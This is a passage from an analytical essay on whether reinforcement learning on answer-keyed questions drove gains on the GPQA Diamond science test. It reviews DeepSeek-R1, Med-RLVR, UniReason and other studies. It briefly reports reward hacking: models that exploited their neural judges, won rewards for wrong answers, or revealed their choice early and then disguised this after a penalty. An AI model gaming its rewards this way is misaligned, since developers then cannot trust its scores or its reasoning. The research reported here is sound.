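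The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares a group of answers to the same question, as in Ma and Hewitt's trivia experiment. Each answer's advantage, A, depends on its reward r:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question, but eight make the arithmetic shorter. Suppose three of the eight match the key and all eight follow the format, so that only the accuracy reward varies. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484:

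- Each right answer: (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ +1.29
- Each wrong answer: (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 ≈ −0.77

If only one answer had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero. The advantage applies to the whole answer, including any bad steps in a chain of thought that ended on the right letter.

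### The scores at each stage

DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. The table includes scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for comparison.

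| Version | What changed | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model, with no imitation | 75.8% | 77.9% |
| R1-Dev1 | The base model imitated a few thousand readable solutions | 66.1% | 59.0% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| R1-Dev3 | More imitation, now including writing and software engineering | 71.2% | 78.1% |
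| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and general requests | 71.5% | 79.8% |

R1-Zero, the version trained without an imitation stage, has the highest GPQA score. It got about eight more questions right than the finished R1, which is too few to prove much on a test of 198. But its score shows that a model can reach that level without copying anyone's worked solutions. The table doesn't include the base model's GPQA score, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning added.

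The step from Dev1 to Dev2 shows the effect of reinforcement learning more clearly. Scores rose 15 points on AIME but only 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, although a program can check answers to both tests equally easily and DeepSeek trained on questions of both kinds. AIME has only 30 problems, so its figure is noisy, but the difference fits the earlier evidence that an answer key alone doesn't guarantee fast progress.

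The last stage also rewarded helpful and harmless replies to general requests, as judged by neural networks. DeepSeek limited these rewards to the final 400 of 1,700 training steps because the model began to exploit the judges if training went on longer. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps on problems with rule-based checks. The more reliable checks allowed much more training, which is the mechanism the checkability thesis proposes.

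Yet the short stage raised the score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat requests, from 75.6 to 92.3, while the GPQA score hardly changed. The gain is less impressive than it looks because DeepSeek had trained its helpfulness judge on verdicts collected with ArenaHard's prompt format.

### Rewards for lucky guesses

When a question has four options, a useless chain of thought that ends in a blind guess gets the full reward one time in four. One of the three right answers in the example above could have been a lucky guess, and training would have reinforced it as strongly as the other two. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies faulty rewards, calls an incorrect solution that is rewarded a false positive. An accurate answer key almost eliminates the opposite error, a correct solution that gets no reward.

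Lucky guesses weaken the training signal but don't reverse it. Suppose four of eight answers reach the right choice by sound reasoning and the other four are guesses. If every guess were wrong, each reasoned answer would have an advantage of +1 and each guess −1. On average, though, one of the four guesses will be right, so five right answers get an advantage of +0.77 each and three wrong ones get −1.29. The four guesses then average −0.77, so training still discourages guessing. The gap between a reasoned answer and the average guess shrinks from 2 to about 1.55, which more training can make up for.

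Shortcuts that work consistently are more dangerous, because more practice strengthens them. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, separate the two problems in a formula for how often flawed reasoning still leads to the right option:

P(right option, given flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The term s is how strongly the model favors the right option for some other bad reason, such as the wrong options being implausible. Adding options reduces λ/n, and making the wrong ones more plausible reduces s.

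DeepSeek-V3.1 checked the reasoning in 400 responses to MMLU-Pro questions, and people reviewed its verdicts. Flawed reasoning earned a reward in 24.1% of responses when there were two options and 9.5% when there were ten. A blind guess among ten options is right 10% of the time, so guessing alone could produce the 9.5% rate only if 95% of responses contained flawed reasoning. Implausible options therefore probably made some of the answers easier to guess.

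The number of answer options had a modest effect on training. Guo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B on MMLU-Pro questions with different numbers of options, then tested both on questions with ten. Llama scored 52.4% after training with two options and 58.6% after training with ten, while Qwen scored 46.7% and 50.1%. Raising the chance of a lucky guess from 10% to 50% therefore lowered scores by three to six points. Some of that drop came from the mismatch between training and test, because models generally did best when both had the same number of options.

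The quality of the wrong options could matter more. With two options per question, Qwen scored 47.0% when the wrong one was the most tempting available and 39.9% when it was the least tempting. When the wrong options were weak, both models soon got many of the training questions right on every attempt, and their reasoning became shorter. Questions with wrong options as tempting as GPQA's should therefore be better for training than most multiple-choice questions.

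### Medical exam questions

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-3B, with reinforcement learning on 10,178 questions from medical board exams. One question asks how to treat a pregnant woman with a urinary infection. Several of the antibiotics listed could cure it, but some might harm the fetus. Choosing among them takes clinical judgment, but doctors agree on such choices well enough for an examiner to write an answer key.

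The model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well on new questions from the same exams as a copy trained on the same answers by supervised fine-tuning. On 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, it did about 8 points better. But the fine-tuned copy was at a disadvantage because it had learned to answer without reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of the rewards from the benefit of reasoning before answering.

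Partway through training, the model also began to use a shortcut. It started its reasoning with the answer, in words such as "The correct answer is C", and then justified it. When the researchers penalized this, the model revealed its choice early in other ways. They had not seen such behavior in mathematics or coding and suspected that the short list of options made it possible. Unlike DeepSeek's model, this one did not start to check its own work.

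Other medical results are modest. Guo and colleagues trained two models on questions from the same source, which raised their average scores across five medical tests by 1.5 and 0.8 points. After they replaced weak wrong options with more tempting ones, the gains over the original models were 3.2 and 3.3 points. In *Open-Medical-R1*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 500 medical exam questions, and its overall MMLU score changed by less than a point.

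### A million science questions

Chen and colleagues trained on science at a much larger scale, using the million questions they had sorted into verifiable and open-ended. They removed any that overlapped with their tests. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, rose from 36.7% to 63.2% on GPQA Diamond, and from 5.6% to 32.4% on their version of the test without answer options.

The two gains are almost the same size, about 27 points, so the model did much more than learn to exploit the options. But by Raman and colleagues' measure, the options also helped it more after training, adding about 14 points beyond what guessing would explain, up from about 7.

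Most of the improvement came from imitation. The researchers collected solutions written by stronger models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1, and chose a million of them for variety. Supervised fine-tuning on these solutions raised the GPQA score to 59.2%. Reinforcement learning on 100,000 verifiable questions then added 3.3 points with options and 6.5 without. The same reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model added 4.4 points with options and 1.8 without.

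This weakens the claim that training on questions with answer keys produces the whole rise. But DeepSeek had trained the models that wrote the solutions partly with reinforcement learning on such questions. Imitation may let a small model acquire, with little compute, what a larger one learned through rewards.

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of scoring answers, starting from a version that scored 47.5% on GPQA Diamond:

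| Training questions | How the answers were scored | GPQA Diamond after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 verifiable | Fixed rules and the key | 52.4% |
| 100,000 open-ended | Rubric plus the reference answer | 50.8% |
| 100,000 open-ended | Single right-or-wrong verdict from a model | 42.7% |
| 100,000 verifiable and 53,000 open-ended | Rules for the first group, rubric for the second | 54.2% |

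The fixed rules worked best on their own, while training on the single verdict left the model worse than it began. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to win rewards for wrong answers. The result supports the thesis that reliable checking matters, but it doesn't test training without a key, because the open-ended questions also had reference answers. Matching the reference counted for more in the reward than any item in the rubric.

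### Keyed questions without options

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) used problems without multiple-choice options. The researchers had OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b write graduate-level problems on topics from mathematics and physics. Each answer was a mathematical object such as an equation, a matrix or a set. The same model then solved each problem eight times. If at least five solutions agreed, the researchers kept the problem and used the majority answer as the key. This produced 248,748 problems with keys, without any expert writing an answer. During training, gpt-oss-120b judged whether each attempt matched the key, which is a form of answer matching.

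The training raised GPQA Diamond scores for all four models, although none of the training problems was multiple-choice.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4% | 39.7% | 12.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base | 11.7% | 33.6% | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.1% | 43.6% | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model | 53.7% | 57.5% | 3.8 |

The largest gains are misleading. Two of the base models started well below the 25% expected from blind guessing, so they must often have failed to give a usable answer. Chen and colleagues measured 36.7% for one of them, Qwen3-4B-Base. From that starting point, its gain would be about 7 points instead of 25. The reasoning model, which could already answer in the required form, gained less than 4 points.

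A second experiment tested which answer format is best for training. The researchers made three sets of problems on the same topics and trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on each. The copy trained on numerical answers scored 43.5% on GPQA Diamond, and the copy trained on mathematical objects scored 43.6%. The copy trained on multiple-choice questions scored only 29.3%, even though GPQA is a multiple-choice test.

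Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice rewards taught the model to work backwards from the options. Poor options may also have contributed, since a language model generated the questions and Guo and colleagues found that weak wrong options spoil training. Either way, a developer who wants a high GPQA score doesn't need to train on GPQA's format and might do better to avoid it.

The most direct evidence that AI progress follows what can be checked comes from changing only the checker used in training. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.6% on GPQA Diamond after training in which gpt-oss-120b compared its answers with the key. With the same problems, it scored 32.3% when a rule-based program did the checking and 31.1% when a small model trained specially for checking did. Replacing the rule-based program with gpt-oss-120b therefore raised the score by about 11 points. The program often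 failed to recognize equal expressions, for example when their terms were in a different order.

The specially trained checker agreed with human judges on 83% of 168 difficult comparisons, against 95% for gpt-oss-120b. Yet the model trained with it did worse than the untrained model on average across all the researchers' tests. The choice of checker hardly mattered when the training problems were competition mathematics with short answers, and GPQA scores then rose to between 44.6% and 46.1%, even though the training data contained no science.

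Removing the options thus gets rid of lucky guesses but introduces errors in matching answers to the key. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured those errors on university-level and competition questions by comparing checkers' verdicts with those of human experts. The best checker correctly judged 96% of answers in chemistry, 92% in physics and 89% in biology.

### What outsiders know about other models

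Neither DeepSeek's list of problems nor the o1 announcement shows what OpenAI trained o1 on. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after that announcement and scored only about six points lower than o1, so this kind of training was clearly practical at the time. That makes it more likely that OpenAI did something similar, but doesn't prove it.

Developers differ in how they use multiple-choice questions in training. According to Guo and colleagues, the developers of two other Chinese models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, either discarded these questions or converted them to open-ended ones, to avoid rewarding guesses. A model can therefore have practiced extensively on science questions with answer keys without seeing any in GPQA's multiple-choice format.

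Outsiders can't work out how much of o1's gain came from training on such questions without knowing how many OpenAI used, in which subjects, and what the same model would have scored without them. DeepSeek published its training stages, but they don't show what R1 would have scored without the science questions, because its reinforcement learning combined science with mathematics, code and logic. If mathematics and code alone would have produced most of the gain, the 22,000 science questions matter much less than their resemblance to GPQA suggests.

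## Whether training on mathematics alone raises science scores

Researchers can separate the effect of training on mathematics from that of training on science questions by leaving the science questions out. Outsiders can do this with an open model but not with o1. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Breaking Barriers* that comparing finished models isn't enough, because developers usually train them on a mixture of subjects, with different methods and settings, and any of these could account for a difference in scores. A controlled experiment trains several copies of the same base model on known data and tests them on subjects that the data left out.

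The argument against the checkability thesis needs a copy trained only on mathematics to become much better at GPQA.

### Rewards and imitation on the same problems

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* describes an experiment that trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, using about 47,000 problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other two learned to imitate correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One imitated solutions written with long reasoning, and the other imitated solutions written with long reasoning switched off. The researchers called the resulting models UniReason.

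| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four "non-reasoning" tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.0% | 42.6% | 45.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| Imitation, long reasoning | 52.0% | 55.9% | 21.1% |
| Imitation, short reasoning | 16.0% | 48.7% | 29.0% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the GPQA score by 15 points, and imitating long solutions raised it by 13. The difference is only three or four questions on a test of 198, so reinforcement learning was not clearly better than imitation for science.

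They were much better for the last column, which covers conversation, following instructions, spotting false statements and common sense about time. One task was to repeat the request word for word and then write an email resigning from a job. The rewarded model did both. The imitating model, which had learned to deliberate at length, reasoned in circles for more than 3,000 tokens about what the instructions meant and never wrote the email.

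Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because the model learns from its own attempts, so the way it writes changes less. The researchers measured this change with KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as they differ. On a test of following instructions, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the model trained with reinforcement learning and 0.283 for the copy that imitated short solutions.

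### The transferability index

To compare models that started from different scores, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* introduces a transferability index (TI). It begins with the relative gain on each test:

relative gain = (score after training − base score) / base score

The index then divides the average relative gain on a group of other tests by the average relative gain on mathematics:

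TI = 100 × (average gain on other tests) / (average gain on mathematics tests)

If mathematics scores improved, a positive index means the other scores also rose on average. An index of 100 means they rose by the same proportion as mathematics. The researchers calculated one index for the non-reasoning tests and another for a group they called "other reasoning", which consisted of GPQA Diamond, a coding test, a planning test called ACPBench and a set of healthcare exams called HEAD-QA.

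The rewarded UniReason model's other-reasoning index was 79.6, but most of that comes from ACPBench, so it doesn't show that the other skills nearly kept up. Recalculating the index from the published scores gives about 84 with ACPBench and about 15 without it. On ACPBench, the base model scored 10.7% and the trained model 65.4%, a relative gain of more than 500%. A later experiment measured 54.3% for the same base model, so the 10.7% was probably a failure to answer in the expected form.

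Dividing by the gain in mathematics also inflates the index when that gain is small. The copy that imitated short solutions has by far the highest other-reasoning index, 741.5, mainly because it improved so little in mathematics.

The researchers also calculated the index for reasoning models that other groups had released. On the non-reasoning tests it was negative for all nine models trained by imitation and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. This supports the claim that reinforcement learning preserves other abilities better, but the index is of little use for judging whether training on mathematics helps with science, and the GPQA scores themselves are a better guide. SimpleRL-14B, trained with rewards on mathematics, has an other-reasoning index of 59.9, yet its GPQA score fell from 49.2% to 39.1%, and the smaller SimpleRL-7B's fell from 37.5% to 29.3%. DAPO-Qwen-32B,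 also trained with rewards on mathematics, has an index of only 15.8, but its GPQA score rose from 33.8% to 52.5%.

### When the gains vanish

Hu and colleagues found much less transfer. They compared each of 14 open models with the model it started from, using 16 tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning (including law, finance and medicine). Accuracy rose by an average of 3.57 points on the kinds of task a model had trained on and fell by 1.48 on other kinds. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11 points in mathematics and 6 in coding but lost 0.27 in general reasoning.

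In a controlled experiment, they then used reinforcement learning to train three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems. One copy trained on mathematics, one on code and one on questions from other subjects. The mathematics copy improved at mathematics and coding but got worse at general reasoning. More surprisingly, the copy trained on other subjects also improved at mathematics and got worse at general reasoning, even though its training questions came with answers to check against.

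Hu and colleagues attribute this to how similar the reasoning is across subjects. Mathematics and code both proceed by definite steps in a formal language, so practice at one helps with the other. Legal and medical questions may have little in common beyond being hard, so less carries over between them. On this view, training on mathematics should raise GPQA scores on questions that resemble mathematics, which fits o1's early lead in physics.

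The negative result supports only a limited conclusion. The tests did not include GPQA, and the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The model in the controlled experiment had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so it may have had less to gain from training on mathematics. Some of the scores also look like formatting failures. A model trained on finance fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, where the possible answers are yes, no and maybe. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the grading program must have rejected most of the answers both before and after training.

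### Two models, one set of problems

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems from the UniReason data. One was again Qwen3-14B-Base, and the other was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Each had 200 steps of reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step.

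| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 75.5% | 87.4% | 80.9% | 82.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Science (scientific knowledge) | 42.2% | 46.4% | 36.7% | 32.5% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling outside programs) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

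Both models got better at mathematics, but their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. The GPQA changes are small and need careful interpretation. Cheng and colleagues also ran GPQA with different settings and 1,024 attempts at each question, which removes nearly all the luck in individual answers. In that run, Qwen's score rose from 36.7% to 45.95%, while Gemma's went from 39.0% to 38.6%. The Qwen gain is therefore probably real, though its size depends on the setup, and Gemma may not have gotten worse.

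Gemma also learned much less mathematics, gaining 2.5 points on AIME 2024 compared with Qwen's 18.8. If Gemma had little new skill to transfer, one would expect a flat GPQA score, and that score doesn't show that mathematical skill fails to help with science.

Cheng and colleagues also trained copies by supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. The Qwen copy scored 56.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47.3% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and 49.7% for one whose reinforcement learning also included 5,000 coding problems. The Gemma copy fell to 32.8%. The researchers suggest that solutions from a Qwen model suited the Qwen copy better than the Gemma copy.

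The same fine-tuned Qwen model scored zero on the Science test, where the base model scored 42.2%. Yet it gained 14 points on GPQA, so it can't have forgotten all its science. A more likely reason is that the Science test limited responses to 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,768 on GPQA, so a model that had learned to reason at length would often reach the limit before answering. Some of what researchers call forgetting may therefore be a change in how a model answers.

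### Better mathematicians, better scores

Imitation beat rewards in one experiment and roughly tied with them in the other, although both experiments used the same base model and nearly the same problems. Differences in how much mathematics each copy learned explain most of this discrepancy. The table shows gains over Qwen3-14B-Base in percentage points.

| Experiment | Training on mathematics | AIME 2024 gain | GPQA Diamond gain |
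|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Rewards | 18.8 | 4.9 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Rewards, with some coding | 31.9 | 7.3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Imitation | 48.7 | 13.7 |
| UniReason | Rewards | 42.7 | 15.1 |
| UniReason | Imitation, long reasoning | 39.0 | 13.3 |
| UniReason | Imitation, short reasoning | 3.0 | 6.1 |

In the first five rows, GPQA rose by roughly a quarter to a third of a point for every point gained on AIME. The ratio was similar whether the copy learned from rewards or from imitation. This suggests that improving at mathematics, by either method, helped with science, though six runs on one base model can't establish a rule, and AIME scores are noisy.

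Unlike the others, the copy in the last row hardly improved at mathematics, yet it still gained six points on GPQA. It may simply have learned to finish a solution and state an answer clearly, which base models often fail to do. If so, the same cause could account for several points of the gain in every row.

Another group trained General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B from the same base model by reinforcement learning on a mixture that included mathematics, chemistry and business. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports that it scored 56.1% on GPQA, slightly below the 57.7% of the model rewarded for mathematics alone, so training on mathematics alone can match training on a broader mixture. However, General-Reasoner gained 13.5 points on GPQA and only 11.4 on AIME 2024, while in the other runs a mathematics gain of that size came with a far smaller gain on GPQA. Direct practice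 on science questions probably accounts for the difference, though the two models' training differed in other ways too.

### Rewarding some correct solutions more than others

In *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the mathematics problems fixed and changed the reward for solving them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, whether the reasoning is elegant or roundabout. Their method adds a bonus for correct solutions that resemble an expert's.

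They measured the resemblance by comparing gradients. A solution's gradient describes how the model's internal numbers would have to change to make that solution more likely, and solutions that use the same method tend to have similar gradients. To save computing time, the researchers used a simplified version based on the model's last layer. In six problems with more than one good method, the average similarity to the expert's solution was 0.45 for solutions that used the expert's method and 0.13 for correct solutions that used another.

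Only correct solutions can get the bonus, which is half the amount by which a solution's similarity exceeds the average for correct attempts at the same problem. If three correct solutions have similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.3. The closest match gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.1, and the other two get 1 each.

After training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 28.31% on GPQA Diamond with ordinary rewards and 30.88% with a bonus for certain correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 32.83% and 34.85%. These are averages over ten training runs, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the differences. The two reward schemes used the same problems and answer key and differed only in which correct reasoning earned more. This is a small piece of evidence that both the content of the reasoning and how easily a program can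 check the result matter for science.

Zheng and colleagues' result is weak evidence that training on mathematics improves science scores. They state only that the base model scored below 29%, so the smaller model trained with ordinary rewards, which scored 28.31%, may not have improved at all. That score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues measured 36.7% for the same base model, so the low scores must partly reflect how each group ran the test.

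### Why the same training can help or hurt

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why mathematics helps with some tasks and harms others. They treat answering a question as two stages. The model first settles on a strategy, such as setting up an equation or trying every case, and then carries it out. Their account of what training does goes as follows:

1. The base model already has some probability of choosing each strategy for a given question.
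2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes the strategies that solve the training problems more likely.
3. The change carries over to a new question to the extent that the model represents that question as similar to the training problems.
4. The new preferences help if the favored strategies include ones that work on the new question. If every strategy that works there is out of favor, the model gets worse.

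If training continues until the model uses only favored strategies on the new question, the probability that it picks one that works is:

P(works, after) = P(favored and works, before) / P(favored, before)

Suppose a model approaches each science question in one of four ways. It sets up equations 20% of the time, tests extreme cases 20%, recalls how similar molecules react 40%, and relies on the wording of the options 20%. Training on mathematics makes it use the first two approaches more often. Suppose also that one physics question can be solved only by setting up equations, and one organic chemistry question only by recalling reactions. The model answers correctly 80% of the time when it uses the approach a question requires, and never otherwise.

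On the physics question, the chance of choosing equations rises from 20% to 0.2 / 0.4 = 50%, so the expected score rises from 16% to 40%. On the chemistry question, the chance of choosing recall falls to zero, and the score falls from 32% to zero. Real training stops before this point, so the middle column below assumes that it has only tripled the odds of each favored strategy against each of the others.

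| Questions on the test | Before | Partway | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 16% | 27% | 40% |
| Chemistry only | 32% | 18% | 0% |
| Half physics, half chemistry | 24% | 22% | 20% |
| Three physics for each chemistry | 20% | 24% | 30% |

The same training lowers the score on an evenly mixed test and raises it on one with more physics. A second model's scores could change in the opposite direction if it started with different habits or treated chemistry less like mathematics. In this account, imitation strengthens only the strategies the teacher used, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that reaches the right answer.

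One of the researchers' examples of harm comes from the ToolUse test. When asked for five facts about axolotls, the base Qwen model made a single correct request to a database. After training on mathematics, it made the same request, then made up the rest of the exchange and repeated the request several times. The grader marked this wrong. Continuing until the problem is finished helps in mathematics but causes errors when the model should stop and wait for another program to respond.

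There is some direct evidence that training narrows a model's choice of strategies. The researchers used a language model to classify by strategy 16 responses to each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts. Those strategies aren't necessarily new, because one that the base model uses once in 100 attempts would be missing from 16 of them about 85% of the time.

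The account is plausible, but it would fit almost any result, because any rise or fall in GPQA scores can be explained afterward by whether the favored strategies suited science. To test it, researchers would have to identify the favored strategies first and then predict which science questions the model will answer better. The proofs also assume a fixed list of strategies and a fixed way of representing questions, and large networks may not have either.

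### How the gains compare with the rise at the frontier

o1 scored 26.7 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and made 54% fewer errors. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score by 4.9 to 15.1 points, depending on the run, and removed 9% to 26% of its errors. The largest gain in points was a little over half the difference between GPT-4o and o1, and the smallest was less than a fifth.

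The models had different starting points, though. GPT-4o already gave usable answers, so o1's gain can't have come from learning to give them, but some of Qwen's may have. Other differences may have limited Qwen's gain. Its runs lasted 140 to 200 steps, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400, and larger models may contain more scientific knowledge for better reasoning to draw on.

Extrapolating from the small runs doesn't show how much of o1's gain came from mathematics. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then trained to step 350 to test them. The curves predicted mathematics scores well but were less reliable for coding and planning, and no curve was fitted to GPQA scores.

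These results undermine the claim that GPQA scores could rise only if developers trained on questions like GPQA's, because at least some models improve by several points without such training. A developer that used both mathematics and science questions, as DeepSeek did, presumably gained from each.

### A keyed test is still a keyed test

A gain on GPQA from training on mathematics alone would show that a model can improve on a kind of task that was missing from its training. But even a large gain wouldn't refute the strong thesis that reinforcement learning improves only skills that developers can check. GPQA questions have an answer key, as the mathematics questions do, so developers could have trained on science questions too.

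The "non-reasoning" tests don't show how training on mathematics affects work that can't be checked automatically. A program can check whether a response followed an instruction or correctly labeled a statement as false. The legal and medical questions that Hu and colleagues used are closer to professional judgment, and models trained on mathematics did no better or got worse on them, but those questions also have stored answers.

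The published GPQA scores don't separate physics from chemistry and biology, so we don't know which subjects improved. If the gain came mostly from physics problems that reduce to algebra, the training and test tasks were not very different. Scores on HEAD-QA, a set of healthcare exams, rose by only 2.6 points in the UniReason experiment and 0.9 in the run by Cheng and colleagues. That run measured the probability the model assigned to each option, so the model had no chance to reason first, and the small gain is weak evidence of how much reasoning would have added.

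Reviewing an experiment, such as the earlier mouse study, would be a harder case. Training on mathematics might encourage useful habits, such as checking each step before accepting a conclusion, but also harmful ones, such as accepting the stated conditions without question, because the conditions in a mathematics problem are almost always true. To find out which effect is stronger, scientists would have to compare the model's reviews from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

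## Causes other than reinforcement learning

Both arguments from the GPQA scores assume that reinforcement learning caused the rise. Four other causes could have contributed: better pretraining, reasoning learned by imitation, better use of abilities that models already had, and leaked test questions. These causes overlap, so their shares of the rise don't have to add up to 100%.

### Better pretraining

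Scores had risen a long way before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on models from several developers, and the table shows some of its results.

| Model | Version released | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 76% |
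| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 69% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% |

The best score rose 23 points in the year to June 2024, before the first reasoning model. That is about 35% of the 65-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. The GPQA paper reported a higher score for GPT-4, 39%, and with that starting point the early share is 15 of 57 points, or 26%. Pretraining probably accounts for most of this early rise, though developers were also improving their fine-tuning.

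If the best score had kept rising by 23 points a year, it would have reached about 65% by December 2024, so the old trend would account for half of o1's 22-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But ordinary models had fallen behind the trend by then, and the best of them in Epoch AI's data scored only 57%. They caught up in February 2025 with GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI did not train to reason at length. Its score of 69% was almost exactly on the old trend and 70% of the way from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's.

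Scores with little or no reasoning kept rising, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 67% in early 2025 to Gemini 3.8 Flash's 88.7% in 2026.

Some of this probably came from later training rather than pretraining. DeepSeek built the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of its ordinary model, V3, on the same base model. The first scored 57% in Epoch AI's runs and the second 68%, so the 11-point gain came from later training.

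Scores with reasoning off therefore give only an upper limit on how much of the rise came from pretraining. With reasoning off, Gemini 3.8 Flash had covered 88% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. If most of the early rise came from pretraining, then pretraining accounts for between about a quarter and 88% of the total rise. Developers could narrow that range by publishing GPQA scores for their base models.

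### Reasoning learned by imitation

A model can learn to reason at length without any rewards and with little training. In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions by Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

They chose the questions from a pool of 59,029, mostly in mathematics, with some in physics, chemistry and biology. They dropped any that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long solutions.

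The researchers also found a simple way to make the model reason for longer. When it generated the marker that ends its reasoning, they replaced the marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and the added word led it to recount and find three.

| Model | Worked solutions it imitated | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 49.0% | 26.7% |
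| s1 | 1,000 | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| s1 with "Wait" | 1,000 | 59.6% | 56.7% |
| R1-distill | 800,000 | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 71.5% | 79.8% |

R1-distill is a model of the same size that DeepSeek fine-tuned on solutions from R1, a process called distillation. The original Qwen model was 22.5 points behind R1 on GPQA. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 solutions closed a third of that gap, and fine-tuning on the 800,000 closed 58%. This fits the earlier result that Cheng and colleagues' copy did better on GPQA after imitating mathematics solutions than after being rewarded for its own.

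Checking the training solutions seems to have mattered little. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason, not just what to answer. They suspect that the model had already seen so much reasoning in pretraining that the examples only activated an existing ability.

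The choice of examples may matter more, but the evidence from GPQA is weak. In a comparison with slightly different settings, the chosen 1,000 examples gave a score of 57.6%, compared with 52.0% for a random 1,000, 59.6% for the 1,000 with the longest solutions and 58.1% for the whole pool. Chance could explain the difference between the first score and each of the others.

Small open models have often improved more dependably through imitation than through reinforcement learning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published models under the same conditions. Changing only the random seed could shift a model's score on a small mathematics test by 5 to 15 points. Most of the gains other groups had reported from applying reinforcement learning to a small distilled version of R1 were within that range. Models fine-tuned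 by imitation improved more consistently, including on newer problems. These tests covered only mathematics, and the models were far smaller than o1.

Imitation explains how reasoning spread between models, but doesn't easily explain how it began. Gemini Flash Thinking and R1 were already reasoning models when developers trained other models to imitate them, and DeepSeek had trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning. When OpenAI built o1, there was no public reasoning model to imitate. OpenAI could have paid people to write out long solutions, but it credited reinforcement learning when it announced the model.

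### Five attempts at each question

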